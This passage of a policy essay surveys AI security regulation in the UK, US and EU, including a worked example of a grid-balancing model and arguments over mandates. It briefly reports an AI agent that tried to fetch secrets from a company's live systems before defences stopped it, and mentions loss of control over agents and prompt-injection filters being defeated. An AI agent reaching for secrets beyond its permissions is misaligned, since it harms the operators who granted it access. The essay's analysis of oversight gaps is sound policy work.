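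According to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, the bill would update the 2018 rules on essential services, which twelve regulators enforce in their own sectors. It focuses on operators and their suppliers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, and that detailed rules and a consultation will follow.

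The AI clause may not cover many incidents. It lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent causes an incident. Miller objects in *Cyber security* that a company cannot lose oversight it never had. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller's company, HelmGuard, found an agent trying to fetch secrets from its live systems. Its defences stopped the attempt, so there was no incident, and reporting such a near miss would remain voluntary. Miller has a commercial interest in agent security, but his objection is sound. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because near misses come before accidents and are far more numerous.

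The bill's omission of government departments is a larger gap. Written evidence to the UK Parliament warned that leaving out the public sector would create an accountability gap, and suggested requiring reports to Parliament on the sector's resilience. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the government promised an amendment committing it only to review whether the new rules should cover government services, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. At the start of December 2026, the bill had not passed, and a National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December.

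### Federal rules in the United States

American rules on AI security mostly bind the government rather than the companies that sell to it. In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21 on how agencies should use AI. For high-impact uses, which include safety-critical functions of infrastructure, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train staff and provide for human oversight. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet these requirements unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

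M-25-22, which covers purchasing, directs agencies to keep control of their data, avoid dependence on one vendor and secure the right to test and monitor what they buy. Contracts should also require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features. These terms help with security, since an agency can't test a change it doesn't know about. But neither memorandum sets a minimum level of resistance to attack for models.

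Until January 2026, agencies also had to collect a security attestation from software vendors. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes this as a self-attestation, meaning the vendor vouched for its own work. According to Crowell's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the Biden administration had planned to write the process into federal purchasing regulations, but the Trump administration withdrew the instruction to do so before it withdrew the attestation requirement.

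In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), OMB director Russell Vought calls the old process "unproven and burdensome" and says that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. So each agency now decides what assurance it needs, and may still ask for the attestation or a software bill of materials. Vought gives no evidence that the old form failed to improve security, and its replacement is equally unproven. A large agency with its own experts may choose better questions than those on the form, though a small agency may not ask any.

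The administration still makes some contract terms compulsory. OMB memorandum M-26-04, issued the month before M-26-05 withdrew the attestation, requires contract terms on whether language models are truthful and politically neutral. An agency buying a language model must therefore address the model's neutrality in the contract, but can decide whether to ask how securely the vendor developed it.

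The US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a policy on securing AI against threats such as adversarial attacks and tampering. It also calls for a framework of security requirements for contractors that supply AI. Contractors have no new duties until the Pentagon puts these requirements into its purchasing rules and contracts.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026, deals mainly with AI as a threat to other systems. Its opening rejects stifling innovation with burdensome regulation. The order directs CISA to issue directives for defending civilian agencies, and BOD 26-04, which sets compulsory patching deadlines, followed eight days later. The order also creates a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily coordinate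 how they find software flaws and distribute patches.

The order limits voluntary early access to models to 30 days, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The full text, copied in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), specifies that this part of the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for new models. The order's toughest language makes it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* concludes that the administration is governing AI through security, infrastructure and procurement policy instead of a separate regulatory regime.

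The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplies more technical detail. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST is also writing "control overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular cases such as fine-tuned predictive models and single agents. Private companies don't have to follow the profile or the overlays, but federal agencies already have to use the catalogue, so the overlays could influence federal systems considerably.

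The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is weaker still. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The signatories cannot be fined for breaking it. But an outside audit could be valuable to buyers if the auditor has enough access and publishes its findings.

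### Switching on a grid-balancing model

A hypothetical electricity transmission company wants a model to help balance its network, where supply must match demand at every moment. Every five minutes, the model would predict both and send certain power stations instructions to raise or lower their output. A bad instruction could overload a line or contribute to a blackout.

If a European operator switches the model on in January 2027, the AI Act's high-risk duties will not yet apply. The operator's main obligations come from the NIS2 directive, which requires its managers to approve security measures covering suppliers, access and incident handling. A separate EU code adds rules for cross-border electricity. Neither the directive nor the code specifies a test against adversarial examples.

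By January 2028 a newly marketed version might be high-risk, but this depends on whether it is a "safety component" in the supply of electricity. The AI Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which fits the model. However, an explanatory passage describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but are not necessary for it to function. A vendor could argue that balancing is part of running the grid. Given the size of the fines, a cautious vendor would treat the model as high-risk, and the work would go roughly as follows:

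1. The vendor assesses the risks, documents its training data, tests robustness and cybersecurity, and builds in logging and a way for people to intervene.
2. It checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the system. For infrastructure, the act does not require an outside inspector.
3. The operator assigns trained staff who can override the model, and makes sure that the data it feeds in is suitable.
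4. Once the model is running, the operator monitors it, keeps its logs for at least six months and tells the vendor about problems. If the model causes a serious and irreversible disruption of the grid, the vendor has two days to report it after finding out.

An operator takes on the vendor's duties if it builds its own model or substantially modifies a purchased one. Fine-tuning could count as substantial modification, so the operator should settle this with the vendor before it starts. Changes that the vendor planned and documented in its original assessment do not trigger a new assessment. The United States treats pre-approved updates to medical devices similarly.

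An American operator has no equivalent AI law, but NERC's grid standards may apply. They cover computers whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. That almost certainly includes a model that sends instructions every five minutes, but probably not one that gives staff a next-day forecast.

If the model is covered and runs in a major control centre, the operator has to isolate and restrict access to it, check where the software came from and that nobody has altered it, and try changes in a test environment first. The operator also needs a plan for supplier risks, including a way to learn of vulnerabilities, and has to report a successful attack within an hour of recognising it. These rules are demanding, but they treat the model as ordinary software and do not require the operator to check whether it is easy to fool.

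An operator that is a federal agency has additional obligations. The Bonneville Power Administration, part of the Department of Energy, balances the grid across much of the Pacific Northwest. M-25-21 would require it to test such a model and assess its effects, in addition to following NERC's standards. A private utility could use the same model without that assessment.

British cybersecurity rules may soon cover companies that control at least 300 megawatts of electricity demand from appliances such as car chargers and heating systems, under a bill described in Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. That is about 43,000 home chargers at 7 kilowatts each. If an attacker made a model switch them all on together, the effect on the grid would resemble the sudden loss of a power station.

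### Evidence from enforcement

The AI Act's high-risk duties have not yet taken effect, so nobody has enforced them. Older rules show what enforcement can look like. In 2019, NERC proposed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its security standards by one utility. The case shows that the regulator checks compliance and that large fines are possible, but also that a utility can break compulsory rules many times.

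Contracts can also lead to penalties. In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle US government claims that it had sold agencies systems with security vulnerabilities while misrepresenting its security practices. Illumina did not admit liability. The claims concerned design and quality control as well as late patches, and were based on what the company had told its customers. A written attestation makes such a case easier to bring, but Vought's memorandum does not discuss this benefit of the attestation form.

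EU countries had until October 2024 to put NIS2 into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so. In the United States, Brookings found that the 2025 inventory was missing safeguards information for more than 85% of deployed high-impact AI uses. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, so this figure shows how much they still had to do, not how many broke the rule.

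Practical help sometimes improves security without a new legal duty. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports Narayan's statement that a central monitoring service had helped to cut the time taken to fix identified weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. Narayan also said that 18 departments in two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities. Both figures come from the minister responsible and concern ordinary software, but they suggest that a regulator will achieve more if it tells organisations what is wrong with their systems as well as setting deadlines.

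### Arguments over mandates

The economic case for binding rules rests on the difficulty buyers have in judging security. A roads agency can measure how accurately a model finds cracks in bridges, but it can't easily measure how the model would cope with a skilled attacker. If buyers cannot recognise the more secure product, they will not pay more for it, and a vendor that spends six extra months on security may lose the market to one that releases early. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to attackers who use AI to find old weaknesses.

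Much of the damage also falls on people who had no part in the purchase. Miller notes that the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to keep Jaguar Land Rover and its suppliers going after an attack stopped the company's factories for more than a month. SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025) cites an official estimate that an attack on critical infrastructure could temporarily raise public borrowing by more than £30 billion. Neither figure is specific to machine learning. Still, a vendor deciding when to release a grid model has little reason to consider such costs unless the law requires it to.

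The long survival of SQL injection, despite a complete remedy that programmers were free to adopt, supports this argument.

Critics of mandates reply that machine learning has no complete security fix that a law could require. If a law had required a prompt-injection filter in 2024, vendors could have complied with products that Nasr and colleagues defeated the following year. Certified defences for image classifiers are mathematically sound but cover only tiny alterations. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of security without naming a method, which leaves makers unsure what will satisfy a regulator.

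Another objection to rules is that organisations will produce documents instead of improving their security. According to written evidence to the UK Parliament, organisations with comprehensive policies and certificates still suffer long disruptions, often because nobody has tested their recovery plans from start to finish. This is a good reason to distrust certificates but a weaker argument against all rules, since a regulator could require organisations to test their recovery plans rather than just write them.

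Mandates may also delay useful systems. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that resilience does not require "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". She also said that compulsory incident reporting would work only if organisations monitored what their agents were doing, which would itself be a substantial duty. Multiple regimes add to the burden, because a company that sells one model in Britain, Germany and the United States may have to describe the same safeguards in three ways. Participants in a discussion of the British code complained of consultation fatigue and an overwhelming number of simultaneous standards projects, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*.

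These objections are strong against rules that prescribe how robust a model must be, but much weaker against rules for the system around it. Engineers already know how to store weights in a format that cannot run code, sign a model file, restrict an agent's permissions and keep logs. Any vendor can also publish an address for reporting flaws without first solving prompt injection, yet Piao, Li and Woods found that 36% of AI vendors gave outsiders no way to report them. The Cyber Resilience Act will require such an address for the products it covers.

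Requiring basic security could also prevent a good deal of harm. In October 2026 attackers heated the fridges in hundreds of French supermarkets and spoiled food worth millions of euros. The head of France's cybersecurity agency mainly blamed control systems that were reachable from the internet with no firewall and weak passwords, HSF Kramer reports. A model connected to those fridges would also have needed a firewall and strong passwords.

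For the model itself, a law can reasonably require the vendor to state which attacks it considered, how it tested for them, what failure rate it found and who accepted the remaining risk. Buyers could compare this document with a competitor's, and after an attack on the grid, investigators could check whether the vendor had run the tests it claimed for that kind of attack. A careless vendor could still fill in the document badly.
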